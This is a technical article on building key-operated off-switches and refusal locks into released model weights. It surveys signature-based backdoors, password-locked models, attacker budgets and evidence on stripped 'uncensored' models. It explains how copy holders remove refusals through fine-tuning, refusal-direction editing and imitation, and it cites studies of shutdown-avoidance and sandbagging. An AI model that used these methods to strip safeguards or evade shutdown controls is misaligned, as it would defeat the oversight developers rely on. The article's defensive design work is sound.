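# Designing shutdown and refusal controls in released AI weights that only key holders can invoke or remove

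## What a keyed control is and why released weights make it hard

A keyed control is a behaviour that a developer builds into an AI model to stop or limit its use, and that anyone with a secret key can easily trigger or remove. Doing either should be hard for anyone who isn't a key holder. Keyed controls are meant for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps a model on its own servers doesn't need a secret inside the model, because it can close an account or turn off the machine. It can't do either to copies that other people run, so any control over those copies has to be built into the model before release.

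### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal

A language model is a network of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next, and training adjusts them to improve the network's output. Anyone with the weights and a standard program for running them has the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file, small enough to run on a single 80 GB graphics processor. Training it took 2.1 million processor-hours, but anyone can copy it by downloading the file.

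As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which gives it broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model responds, largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Others can also fine-tune a model once its weights are published. A hospital can fine-tune one to write medical notes, for example, and such uses are much of the reason for publishing weights. But every round of fine-tuning adjusts the same weights, so a later round can undo what an earlier one put in.

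Refusal training is fine-tuning of this kind. The developer trains the model on harmful requests until it declines them, as OpenAI did for its two models with requests for illicit advice and other harmful requests. The trained model tends to refuse inputs that resemble the training cases, but training adds no rule to the weights that a reader could find and check. The knowledge needed to answer usually stays in the model.

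A filter is a separate program that reads the user's input or the model's output and blocks what it classes as harmful. Commercial services rely heavily on filters. Bengio and colleagues distinguish filters from safeguards "baked into the model parameters", and this distinction determines what can count as a control on open weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with the weights can easily disable an external filter, since they can choose not to run it.

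### Two controls and three acts

The two controls are the off-switch, which makes a model stop giving useful output, and the refusal, which makes it decline certain requests while answering the rest. The off-switch does nothing until someone uses the key to start it. The refusal is active from the day of release, and the key suspends it.

To *invoke* a control is to make it act. To *unlock* it is to lift it with the key, as the developer intended. For example, a vetted virology laboratory might unlock the refusal on questions in its own field. To *strip* a control is to remove or disable it without the key. A copy holder, meaning anyone who has the weights but not the key, should be unable to strip either control or invoke the off-switch. A published model may run inside thousands of other people's products, and a forged stop signal could stop the model in all of them.

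### Keys, signatures, backdoors, unlearning and watermarks

A secret key is a string of data too long and too random to guess. The simplest lock stores a copy of the key and compares it with the one supplied, which works badly when the lock is a public file. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) presents a construction that stores a secret key inside the network. It depends on obfuscation, which rewrites the network to hide its inner workings. Without obfuscation, anyone who inspected the network could read the key.

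Public-key signatures avoid the problem by using two keys. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition. The signer keeps a secret signing key and publishes a verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check that a signature belongs to a message, but nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice. A model file then needs to contain only the verification key, which is already public.

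A backdoor is a hidden link from a trigger (an input, or some feature of an input) to a behaviour. Most of the literature treats backdoors as attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that orders a loan classifier from a dishonest contractor, who can then get any application approved by changing a few bits of it. A keyed off-switch is a backdoor that the developer plants to make the model stop. The signature-based backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues has a property they call non-replicability, meaning that someone who has seen valid triggers still cannot make a new one. A fixed secret phrase lacks this property, because any outsider who sees it can use it on every other copy of the model.

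Unlearning is training meant to remove a capability or knowledge from a finished model. Where it works, someone who removes the refusal from a copy of the model gains little, but the key holder also has nothing to unlock. Unlearning is therefore better suited to knowledge that nobody should get from the model than to knowledge reserved for a few. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have so far struggled to make unlearning robust.

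A watermark is a keyed statistical signal in a model's weights or outputs that a detector can find. It can help an investigator tell which model produced a text or which release a modified copy came from, but it doesn't prevent any use of the model. Casper and colleagues distinguish watermarks added by a special decoding routine during generation, which a user can switch off, from watermarks in the weights themselves, which take more work to remove.

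### Why invoking and removing are separate goals

Signatures can restrict who invokes a control, but they don't determine who can remove it. In the construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, a signature checker runs in parallel with the original classifier and takes over the output when it receives a valid signature. Even someone with the full description of the network cannot feasibly find an input that triggers the checker. But the construction is not designed to hide the checker from that person, and anyone who finds it in their copy can remove it and keep the rest of the network. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) uses the same mechanism for protection, for example to give true predictions only to users with a signing key. Its proofs cover opponents with black-box access, who see inputs and outputs but not the file, so they don't cover opponents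 who have a copy of released weights.

Passwords have a similar weakness. A developer can train a model to answer certain requests only when the prompt contains a password. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) note that even if the password is impossible to guess, an adversary with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model into the unlocked behaviour without it. They therefore put the key into the arrangement of the weights instead.

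| Design | Can only key holders invoke it? | Can only key holders remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training, no key | No: any harmful request sets it off | No: fine-tuning strips it |
| Refusal that a password in the prompt lifts | No: refusing is the default | No: fine-tuning works without the password |
| Off-switch behind a signature checker beside the network | Yes: outsiders cannot forge the trigger | No: a copy holder can delete the checker |
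| Refusal that resists fine-tuning, with an unlocking key | No: refusing is the default | Yes, for as long as the resistance holds |
| Off-switch with a signed trigger that also resists tampering | Yes | Yes, for as long as the resistance holds |

A "no" in the middle column is harmless for a refusal, which should act for everyone, but would be a serious fault in an off-switch. The last two rows are design targets, and most of the difficulty is in the condition they state.

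### The copy holder runs the machine

Anyone who holds a copy of the weights runs the computation, can read every parameter and can change any of them. Each power defeats a different kind of design. The holder chooses the inputs, so an off-switch that waits for a signed message does nothing if the holder withholds the message. Reading the parameters reveals any secret the developer left in them. The power to change parameters is probably the worst of the three, because using it requires no understanding of how the control works. Fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour the holder wants shifts whichever weights matter.

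Many users lack the skill or motive to strip a safeguard, as Bengio and colleagues observe, but they can download a copy from someone who has done it. In May 2026, Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models with refusal removed, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). A control that stops average users but not experts may therefore work only until an expert uploads a copy without it.

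Sellers of ordinary software face the same problem in copy protection, where security researchers call such attacks man-at-the-end attacks. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (Canavese, Regano and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who controls the device, runs the program under inspection tools, extracts embedded cryptographic keys and bypasses licence checks. The program cannot rely on anything else on that device. Methods with strong cryptographic guarantees slow programs down by orders of magnitude, so the techniques in use are meant to delay attackers enough that an attack costs more than it earns. Their record is mixed at best. An industry survey cited in the paper put the unlicensed share of installed software at 37%.

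Open weights are in one respect harder to protect than ordinary software. A software vendor can keep part of the protection on a remote server and refuse service to a program that fails its checks. An open-weight model runs offline, so all of the protection has to be in the file that the attacker holds.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma in terms of two kinds of steerability. Safety requires high *authorised steerability*, which is the builders' ability to reliably make a model stop or refuse. Security requires low *unauthorised steerability*, which is attackers' ability to make it do what the builders ruled out. In current open-weight models the two rise together. Hoscilowicz gave open-weight Qwen3 models 76 scenarios that invite behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or self-replication, with a short instruction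 at the end of each prompt. For one 30-billion-parameter version, an instruction favouring such behaviour produced it in 81.69% of responses, and an instruction against it cut the share to 2.82%. The set is small and another model did the scoring, but the 79-point gap is too large for either limitation to explain. The experiment tested only prompts, whereas anyone with a copy of the weights can also change them. Hoscilowicz concludes that withholding the weights is the only widely deployed way to keep authorised steerability without the unauthorised kind.

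### Nobody can recall a release

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Hosting platforms can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues say takedowns are a real barrier to casual misusers. Motivated ones can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. In an early case from 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. By then, several people had downloaded the model and put it back online, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

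Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company found that an update to GPT-4o, which it served from its own machines, had made the model flatter users excessively, so it restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI acknowledged at release that determined attackers could fine-tune the model past its refusals, and that the company would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also starts from the premise that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

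A designer of keyed controls therefore gets one attempt per release. A flaw found a week later stays in every existing copy, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. A leaked key likewise keeps working on every existing copy. The defence in the file also stays fixed while attack methods improve.

### What remains unsolved for open-weight safeguards

Casper and colleagues list sixteen open technical problems, in five groups that follow a model's life:

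- Training data: which harmful capabilities developers can keep out by filtering the data, how to filter at scale and across languages, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless material.
- Training algorithms: unlearning that survives tampering, edits to a model's beliefs without side effects, and resistance to harmful information that a model retrieves from outside.
- Evaluation: rigorous benchmarks for tampering, the choice of modifications that represent the worst case, a systematic way to find the strongest attacks and defences, and tests that scale to thousands of models.
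- Staged release: the theft risk and the cost of splitting a model between user and server, and the practicality of hardware locks and of computing on encrypted data.
- Provenance: watermarks that outlast common modifications, methods for tracing a model's ancestry, and proofs of how a developer trained it.

None of the sixteen problems is about a key-operated control inside freely runnable weights. Hardware locks and encrypted computation are the closest, but Casper and colleagues treat both as intermediate steps before a full release, since under either one the user cannot run the whole model independently. A keyed control also depends on solving several of the other problems, above all tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make this laborious. They also read the documentation of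 ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025, one per organisation. No developer mentioned training for tamper resistance, though some may have done so without reporting it. Only OpenAI reported testing its own model against fine-tuning attacks before release.

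## Writing down who may do what, and against which attacker

How hard a control is to remove depends on who is trying and what resources they have, so a designer should settle both before choosing a mechanism. Developers often leave the attacker vague. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that two laboratories can then appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers, which makes their results impossible to compare. To avoid this, the designer should write a specification with requirements that a tester can check and a budget for each kind of attacker.

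### Five requirements

Let M be the model before the developer adds the control, M* the released model with the control in it, and k the secret key. U is usefulness, measured as a score on ordinary tasks. The definitions below are for an off-switch. They draw on Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of non-replicability and on the definitions for watermarks made from backdoors in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018). Two of the definitions below are written as games, which in cryptography are contests with fixed rules, here between a developer and an attacker.

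1. *Effectiveness*: the model stops when a key holder uses the key. Pr[M* stops on an input with a valid trigger] ≥ 1 − α.
2. *Silence*: the control does nothing otherwise. Pr[M* stops on an ordinary input] ≤ β.
3. *Unforgeability*: nobody else can invoke the control. The attacker receives M* and valid triggers for inputs of their choice, but not k. They win by producing a new input that stops M*. Pr[win] should be negligible, roughly the chance of guessing the key.
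4. *Strip resistance*: nobody else can remove the control cheaply. The attacker receives M* and a description of the method, but not k, spends at most B, and returns a model M′. They win if M′ ignores valid triggers and U(M′) ≥ U(M*) − δ. Pr[win] ≤ p.
5. *Preserved performance*: the control costs ordinary users almost nothing. U(M*) ≥ U(M) − ε.

The developer picks the tolerances α, β, δ, ε and p. A key that unlocks a refusal has to lift the control instead of starting it. Without the key, the refusal should hold throughout its field and not affect other questions, and no outsider should be able to make an input that works as the key.

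Silence needs a strict tolerance. If products built on the model handle a million requests a day, a β of one in 100,000 means ten false stops a day. Testing can only bound the rate. When n ordinary inputs produce no false stop, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, so establishing even this β takes 300,000 clean trials. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger property for their signature construction. With only query access to the two classifiers, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and the backdoored version differ. This implies that the backdoored version preserves the original's performance.

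In the unforgeability game, an attacker wins only by producing a new trigger. The game therefore doesn't cover replaying an old one, which in practice would stop every copy that accepts it. Putting an expiry date in the signed message doesn't help much, because an offline model has to get the date from the machine it runs on.

### Why strip resistance needs a budget

No developer can promise that a control is impossible to remove. Adi and colleagues point out two trivial ways to "remove" a backdoor that a definition has to exclude. An attacker can ruin the model so that neither the backdoor nor anything else works, or train a new model that never had the backdoor. In the game above, the usefulness condition excludes the ruined model and the budget excludes the new one.

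Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, set up the problem the same way for language models. Their attacker has unrestricted access to the weights but limited computation, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. They assume that no attacker will spend a significant fraction of the pre-training cost, since at that price they could train a model without safeguards. They also note that a defender could get excellent tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but this would make the model useless.

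Adi and colleagues define how hard a backdoor must be to remove by comparison rather than as a fixed amount of work. Suppose a procedure turns the marked model into an accurate model without the backdoor in time t. They call the backdoor persistent only if the same procedure, started from any other model, would also produce an accurate model in time t, so that having the marked model saves the attacker no time. Any refusal that a short fine-tuning run removes fails this standard, because the same run on random weights would produce a model that outputs gibberish.

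The comparison suggests an upper limit for B. An attacker wants a useful model without the control and will take the cheapest route to one, so there is little point in setting B above

min(cost of training an equal model, cost of imitating this one, cost of using a substitute).

Designers are most likely to forget the last term. If another open-weight model is just as capable and already has its refusals removed, an attacker can download that one instead, and strip resistance in the new release protects very little. Strip resistance matters where the new model can do something that the others can't.

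Off-switches are especially vulnerable to imitation, which means training a second model on the outputs of the first. A silent off-switch leaves no trace in ordinary outputs, so the second model won't have it, and the less the switch affects those outputs, the more cleanly imitation gets rid of it. Refusals resist imitation better because a locked model doesn't produce the answers an imitator needs. An imitator can still get those answers from an unlocked copy if a customer is careless with it.

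### Five attacker levels

Attackers differ in what they can touch:

- Prompts only. The attacker writes inputs and reads outputs, as any customer of a hosted service can.
- Control of inference. The attacker runs a copy, and so chooses its standing instructions and sampling settings, discards outside filters, compresses the weights and decides which messages reach the model.
- A small fine-tuning run. The attacker trains the copy further on anything from a handful to a few thousand examples, usually on one machine.
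- Direct editing with white-box access. The attacker reads the weights and internal activations and changes chosen parts of them, for example to suppress the refusal direction, a direction in the activations along which the model largely decides whether to refuse.
- Large retraining or imitation. The attacker spends a noticeable fraction of what the developer spent.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort attackers by resources instead. Their four types are ordinary users with off-the-shelf bypasses, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer's own staff. Since ordinary users can download a model whose controls a professional team has removed, the assumed attack budget has to cover the most capable person likely to publish a copy.

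The specification should list the ordinary modifications that the control must survive, because these could disable it even without an attacker. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally erode safety training. People also routinely compress models to fit smaller machines, for example by rounding the weights.

### Which attacks people actually use

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the fullest count of models in circulation whose makers deliberately removed the refusals. The team searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 such models, which other people had repackaged into 8,164 compressed copies. The totals are approximate because the search relied on keywords and an AI classifier, and it counted repositories instead of distinct sets of weights. They also exclude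 private copies.

The people who make these models are mostly not the ones who distribute them. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers, only 24% of whom also redistributed models, while three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Others made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, so taking down an original removes only one of several copies. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the site removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3, a highly capable Chinese open-weight model, that its maker had marketed for offensive hacking. Another stripped GLM-5.3 by the same maker stayed up. The maker reported that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, so great size doesn't seem to protect a model from being stripped.

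The middle levels, fine-tuning and direct editing, account for nearly all of this. Direct editing required a working knowledge of a model's internals until late 2025, when a programmer released a tool that does it with a single command. Output of new stripped originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338, according to 10a Labs, and the tool produced 54% of them in the first quarter of 2026. Zhang places anyone who can alter weights in the fourth of five skill tiers, "Expert". That was a fair description before the tool existed, but an attacker now needs roughly the skill to install software. Skill is therefore a poor basis for a budget, because a published tool can suddenly remove the need for it, whereas computing costs fall more gradually.

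Prompt attacks are also common, mainly against hosted models, whose weights the attacker can't reach. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a subscription chatbot, advertised to criminals on the open web, that resold access to xAI's Grok with its safeguards bypassed. Anyone with a local copy of a model controls its inference. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that integrate or recommend stripped models, and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve lawful or harmful purposes.

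10a Labs does not describe large-scale retraining or imitation among the techniques it covers. This is weak evidence about what attackers would do against a stronger control, because they have little reason to pay for retraining while a free tool works. A developer who blocks the cheaper methods should expect some attackers to turn to retraining or imitation.

Such a block may reduce the use of stripped models less than it reduces their supply. New projects built on stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and the rise began before the one-command tool appeared. 10a Labs links the rise to easier downloading and installation. If that is right, halving the number of people able to strip a model would do little to reduce the use of stripped copies.

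### Does easier control mean easier misuse?

Making the controls hard to strip may also make it harder for the developer to shape the model. Hoscilowicz claims that authorised and unauthorised steerability rise together, on the grounds that a model responds to an intervention no matter who applies it.

Hoscilowicz's figures allow a rough test. If the argument is right, training a model to follow its builders' instructions should also make it follow bad ones. This held for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Compared with the raw pre-trained version, the instruction-tuned one showed behaviour such as avoiding shutdown 22 points more often when the prompt encouraged it, and 23 points less often when the prompt forbade it. In the 4-billion-parameter model, tuning cut the forbidden behaviour by 19 points but raised the encouraged behaviour by only 6. Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into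 differences of a few points, but the smaller model's results tentatively suggest that obedience to good and bad instructions need not increase by the same amount.

A more basic problem with using this experiment as evidence is that it does not distinguish a builder from a misuser, since both would add a sentence to the end of a prompt. Authorised steerability could not have risen alone, because the authorised party had nothing that the other party lacked. A key changes this, because a signed trigger makes the model's response depend on who intervenes. The argument therefore fails for invoking a control, but it still holds for stripping one, because fine-tuning the weights does not require the key.

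Hosted models also show that a model can resist attackers without being less responsive to its operators. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The team works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and has an interest in the comparison. Still, it is hard to attribute the difference to Claude being less responsive to its operators.

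The important question seems to be who can change the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that an early fine-tuning attack worked on both the open-weight Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model whose customers could order fine-tuning. But as the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a developer who releases weights openly permanently gives up remedies that a host keeps. The paper therefore goes too far when it infers that restricting open releases leaves the more fundamental weakness untouched.

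For a keyed control, the conflict is real but narrower than Hoscilowicz's argument implies. A hospital that adapts a model to its notes and an attacker who trains away a refusal run the same procedure on different data. The developer has to make removing the refusal hard while keeping ordinary adaptation easy. If the specification measures usefulness only at release, a model that nobody can adapt would pass, so the requirement to preserve performance should also cover a few typical fine-tuning jobs.

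### A worked specification

Suppose a developer plans to release Model V, an invented model with 8 billion parameters and special training for virology laboratories. It refuses hazardous virology questions unless a vetted laboratory unlocks them, and it has an off-switch activated by a signed trigger. People who strip safeguards from models often target ones of this size. Of the entries that 10a Labs found, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

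The developer first estimates the cost of rebuilding the model. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or part of one. With 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs 500,000 hours, which costs $1 million at $2 an hour. The developer sets the largest attacker budget at 5% of that, or $50,000. This percentage is a judgement, chosen to be low enough that an attack is clearly cheaper than rebuilding and high enough to cover a determined small group.

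The general requirements, with their tolerances, are:

- Effectiveness: a signed trigger stops the model in at least 99.9% of trials, and a valid key unlocks the refusal in at least 99%.
- Silence: no false stop in 300,000 ordinary conversations, and refusal of at most 1% of harmless biology questions.
- Unforgeability: no new valid trigger or unlocking key from an attacker who has the weights and 1,000 old triggers, short of breaking a standard signature scheme.
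- Preserved performance: a loss of at most one point on each general benchmark, both at release and after three typical fine-tuning jobs.

The developer states strip resistance separately for each attacker level. Every attacker except the first has the weights and a full description of the method. An attack counts as successful only if the stripped copy keeps at least 95% of Model V's general score. The test uses only questions that the best freely available model of similar size still gets wrong after the same spending, so that the developer doesn't take credit for withholding answers an attacker could get from that model.

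| Attacker level | Computing budget | Working time | Highest attack success rate on guarded questions | Signed off-switch must still work in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | $100 | 1 week | 5% | 99.9% of trials |
| Control of inference | $1,000 | 1 week | 5% | 99% of trials, if the trigger reaches the model |
| Small fine-tuning run | $2,000 | 1 month | 10% | 95% of trials |
| Direct editing | $5,000 | 1 month, one expert | 10% | 95% of trials |
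| Large retraining or imitation | $50,000 | 6 months, small team | 20% | No requirement |

Two entries record limits that no design can remove. A holder who controls inference can always withhold the trigger, so the second row includes a condition. Training another model to imitate this one produces a model without the switch, so the requirement in the last row is blank.

The third and fourth rows are hard to meet. A signature checker beside the network fails the fourth, and ordinary refusal training fails both. Tse and colleagues report that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of modifications that someone with the weights can make. A developer who cannot meet a row can publish a lower figure, remove the dangerous knowledge before release, or keep the model on its own servers.

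## Passwords that lift a refusal

The simplest keyed control is a model fine-tuned to refuse guarded questions, or to answer them badly, unless the prompt contains a short text password. It requires no change to the network's architecture or the software that runs it. This can work fairly well on a hosted service, but on released weights it fails the strip-resistance requirement, and experiments since 2024 have shown why.

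### Training the lock

The developer starts with a finished model, a set of guarded questions and a full answer to each. Every guarded question goes into the training data twice. One copy is plain and has a refusal as its answer, while the other has the password in front and keeps the full answer. A batch of ordinary questions with their usual answers stops the model from learning to refuse everything. Fine-tuning then minimises the loss

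L = − Σ log p(refusal | x) − Σ log p(full answer | k + x) − Σ log p(usual answer | z)

where x is a guarded question, k the password, z an ordinary question, and p(y | x) the probability that the model assigns to text y after prompt x. Each term shrinks as the model makes the wanted text more likely. The two copies of a guarded question differ only in the password, so the first two terms can both become small only if the model's output comes to depend on it.

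This loss covers only the prompts in the training data, so it doesn't determine how the model treats a misspelt password unless the developer adds examples with wrong passwords. The second term also requires the model to keep the guarded ability, since it has to give the full answer whenever the password is present.

### The founding experiment

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced these models to test evaluation methods, not to lock released weights. Evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities often fine-tune a model to bring out what it can do, and they need to know whether this misses anything. With a password-locked model, they can measure the hidden ability by supplying the password, then compare it with what fine-tuning brings out.

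The team locked models of about 7 billion parameters so that they performed at full strength only when given the password. Otherwise, they imitated a much weaker model, usually one with 1 billion parameters. The main tasks were 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, explanations of errors in code, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The team then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without using the password.

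On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and going from 4 demonstrations to 512 added little. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, usually even when the team had given each branch its own password. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, later found that one correct demonstration of the locked task fully restored locked models ten times the size, with 70 billion parameters.

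Recovery was incomplete in several cases, most of which came down to poor training material:

- For explanations of code errors, fine-tuning on reference answers left a large gap. Samples from the full-strength model closed it, but an attacker would normally need the password, or someone who has it, to get those.
- Demonstrations from a weaker model lifted the locked model above that weaker model but left it short of its full performance, however many the team used.
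- Reinforcement learning, in which the attacker only scores the model's own attempts, recovered most of the programming ability. It did much worse on mathematics, where the imitated model was so bad that there were few correct attempts to reward.
- Training on subjects outside the locked set did little.

The team also trained tiny models from scratch in the locked state, on a toy task of chaining simple functions. Unlocking these models still took little data, though two to four times as much as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning.

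These gaps are somewhat reassuring for a designer, but less than they seem. An attacker needs a few correct answers from the guarded field. These are trivial to find for programming and harder to find for hazardous virology, though answers from one narrow part of the field may be enough. However, Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their locks resistant, so their figures do not show the best a password lock could do.

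### Three later locks and their attackers

Later designs aim at real access control. Their results look much better, largely because their attackers could do much less.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, lock chosen areas of knowledge and leave the rest open. Their key is ten random tokens placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. In place of the loss above they use preference training, which compares a preferred response y⁺ with a rejected one y⁻:

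L = −log σ( β [ log f(y⁺)/f₀(y⁺) − log f(y⁻)/f₀(y⁻) ] )

Here f is the probability under the model in training, f₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the prompt contains the key, the full answer is the preferred response and the refusal is the rejected one, and without the key the preference is reversed.

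The team locked medical advice in one test and facts about invented authors in another, using three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. With the key, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.5 on medical questions, compared with 91.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same material. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that, without a key, the three models answered about 1%, 11% and 17% of the locked author questions and below 1% of the medical ones, so the refusals were less reliable than the headline scores suggest. Model V's specification in the previous section allows at most 5%, even under attack.

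Liu and colleagues tested only attacks that entered wrong keys, ten at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. They do not report testing any attack that used the weights.

*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents IdentityLock, which makes a model refuse every request unless the prompt opens with a wake word, such as a greeting that includes the model's name. The model is trained with the plain loss on a data set in which 90% of the examples contain the wake word and keep their answers, while the other 10% lack it and get a refusal. The method is meant for a company that fine-tunes a model on someone else's servers and fears that its account credentials will leak. An attacker with those credentials could send prompts but would not have the weights. Without the wake word, most locked models answered few or no questions. Exceptions include GPT-4o mini, a commercial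 model, which still answered 19% of medical questions.

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) uses adapters instead of a password to control refusals. It is designed for a provider that wants to sell features such as mathematics or database queries separately. Each feature has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to make the model refuse that feature. The training first finds the disturbance to the model's internal activations that most encourages an answer, then teaches the model to refuse despite it. When a customer logs in, the server attaches the adapters for every feature the customer has not paid for. Adding several adapters together made the model refuse almost everything, so the method caps the strength of their sum in each layer at or slightly below that of the strongest single adapter.

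He and colleagues report a 100% refusal rate on locked features, attack success rates of at most 5%, and a loss of at most 7% on the remaining features. The same prompt attacks succeeded 12% to 97% of the time against a password lock they built for comparison. They were testing their own method against a rival, so the exact gap deserves some caution, but it suggests that password locks can be weak even on a hosted service.

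The strongest attacker that He and colleagues consider has an identical local copy for working out prompts, but can't alter the copy on the server. They say that fine-tuning can reactivate locked features for someone with the weights, and that their setting rules this out. Releasing the weights would remove that protection. If the developer published the base model and the adapters separately, a copy holder could leave the adapters off. If the developer merged them first, the result would be a model with a trained refusal, which could be fine-tuned like any other.

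| Design | What lifts the lock | What the attacker could do in the tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models (Greenblatt and colleagues) | Password in the prompt | Fine-tune the weights | One demonstration often restored most of the ability |
| SudoLM (Liu and colleagues) | Ten-token key in the system prompt | Guess keys | No guess worked |
| IdentityLock (Su and colleagues) | Wake word at the start of the prompt | Send prompts and guess wake words | Some guesses worked |
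| Locket (He and colleagues) | The server leaves an adapter off | Send prompts worked out on a local copy | At most 5% of attacks succeeded |

Only the attackers in the first row could change the weights, as anyone with a copy can. The other three results apply only to the first attacker level in Model V's specification, where attackers can only use prompts.

### Wrong passwords that work

A cryptographic check accepts only the correct password, whereas a fine-tuned model may also accept similar strings, because it has only learned to tell apart the prompts in its training data. Ten random tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10⁴⁵ different passwords, which is far too many to try. But if the model accepts more than one of them, an attacker needs fewer guesses than that number suggests.

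IdentityLock can be unlocked with the wrong wake word. When the wake word was an ordinary dictionary word, each of the three synonyms that Su and colleagues tried unlocked the model on more than 99% of questions, and unrelated words unlocked it on 17% and 33%. A made-up wake word resisted wrong words much better, although one of three near-synonyms still worked almost every time. Much of this weakness is probably because the method's refusal examples contain no wake word at all, so the model was never trained to reject a wrong one.

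Adding wrong passwords to the training data helps, but the evidence on how much is mixed. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unwanted traits, such as reckless advice, that a model picks up during fine-tuning. The researchers tied each trait to a password so that it would rarely appear otherwise. In all six test settings, the correct password brought out far more of the trait than the most effective wrong or altered one. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) then tried the method on newer models with about 30 billion parameters and found that variants of the password could bring the behaviour back.

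Checking for an exact key match would remove the problem. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a prompt reaches the adapter that reveals private data only if it begins with the correct key. Every other prompt goes to an adapter that withholds the data. All 3,922 test prompts reached the correct adapter, including those with slightly altered keys. On a server, this is a clear improvement over a learned password. In a released model, it would provide little protection, because anyone with both adapters could load the revealing one directly.

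### The password guards a path, and the ability stays

The main weakness of a password lock on open weights is that anyone with a copy can make the model answer guarded questions by default, without guessing the password. The locked model already contains everything it needs to answer them, and the password only selects between two learned behaviours, answering and refusing.

The loss makes this plain. To strip the lock, a copy holder fine-tunes on a few guarded questions with full answers, minimising

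L′ = − Σ log p(full answer | x)

This reverses the first term of the developer's loss, and that term doesn't contain the password k. A key of ten thousand tokens therefore protects against fine-tuning no better than a key of ten. This weakness led El Feghali and colleagues to look for another place to put the key.

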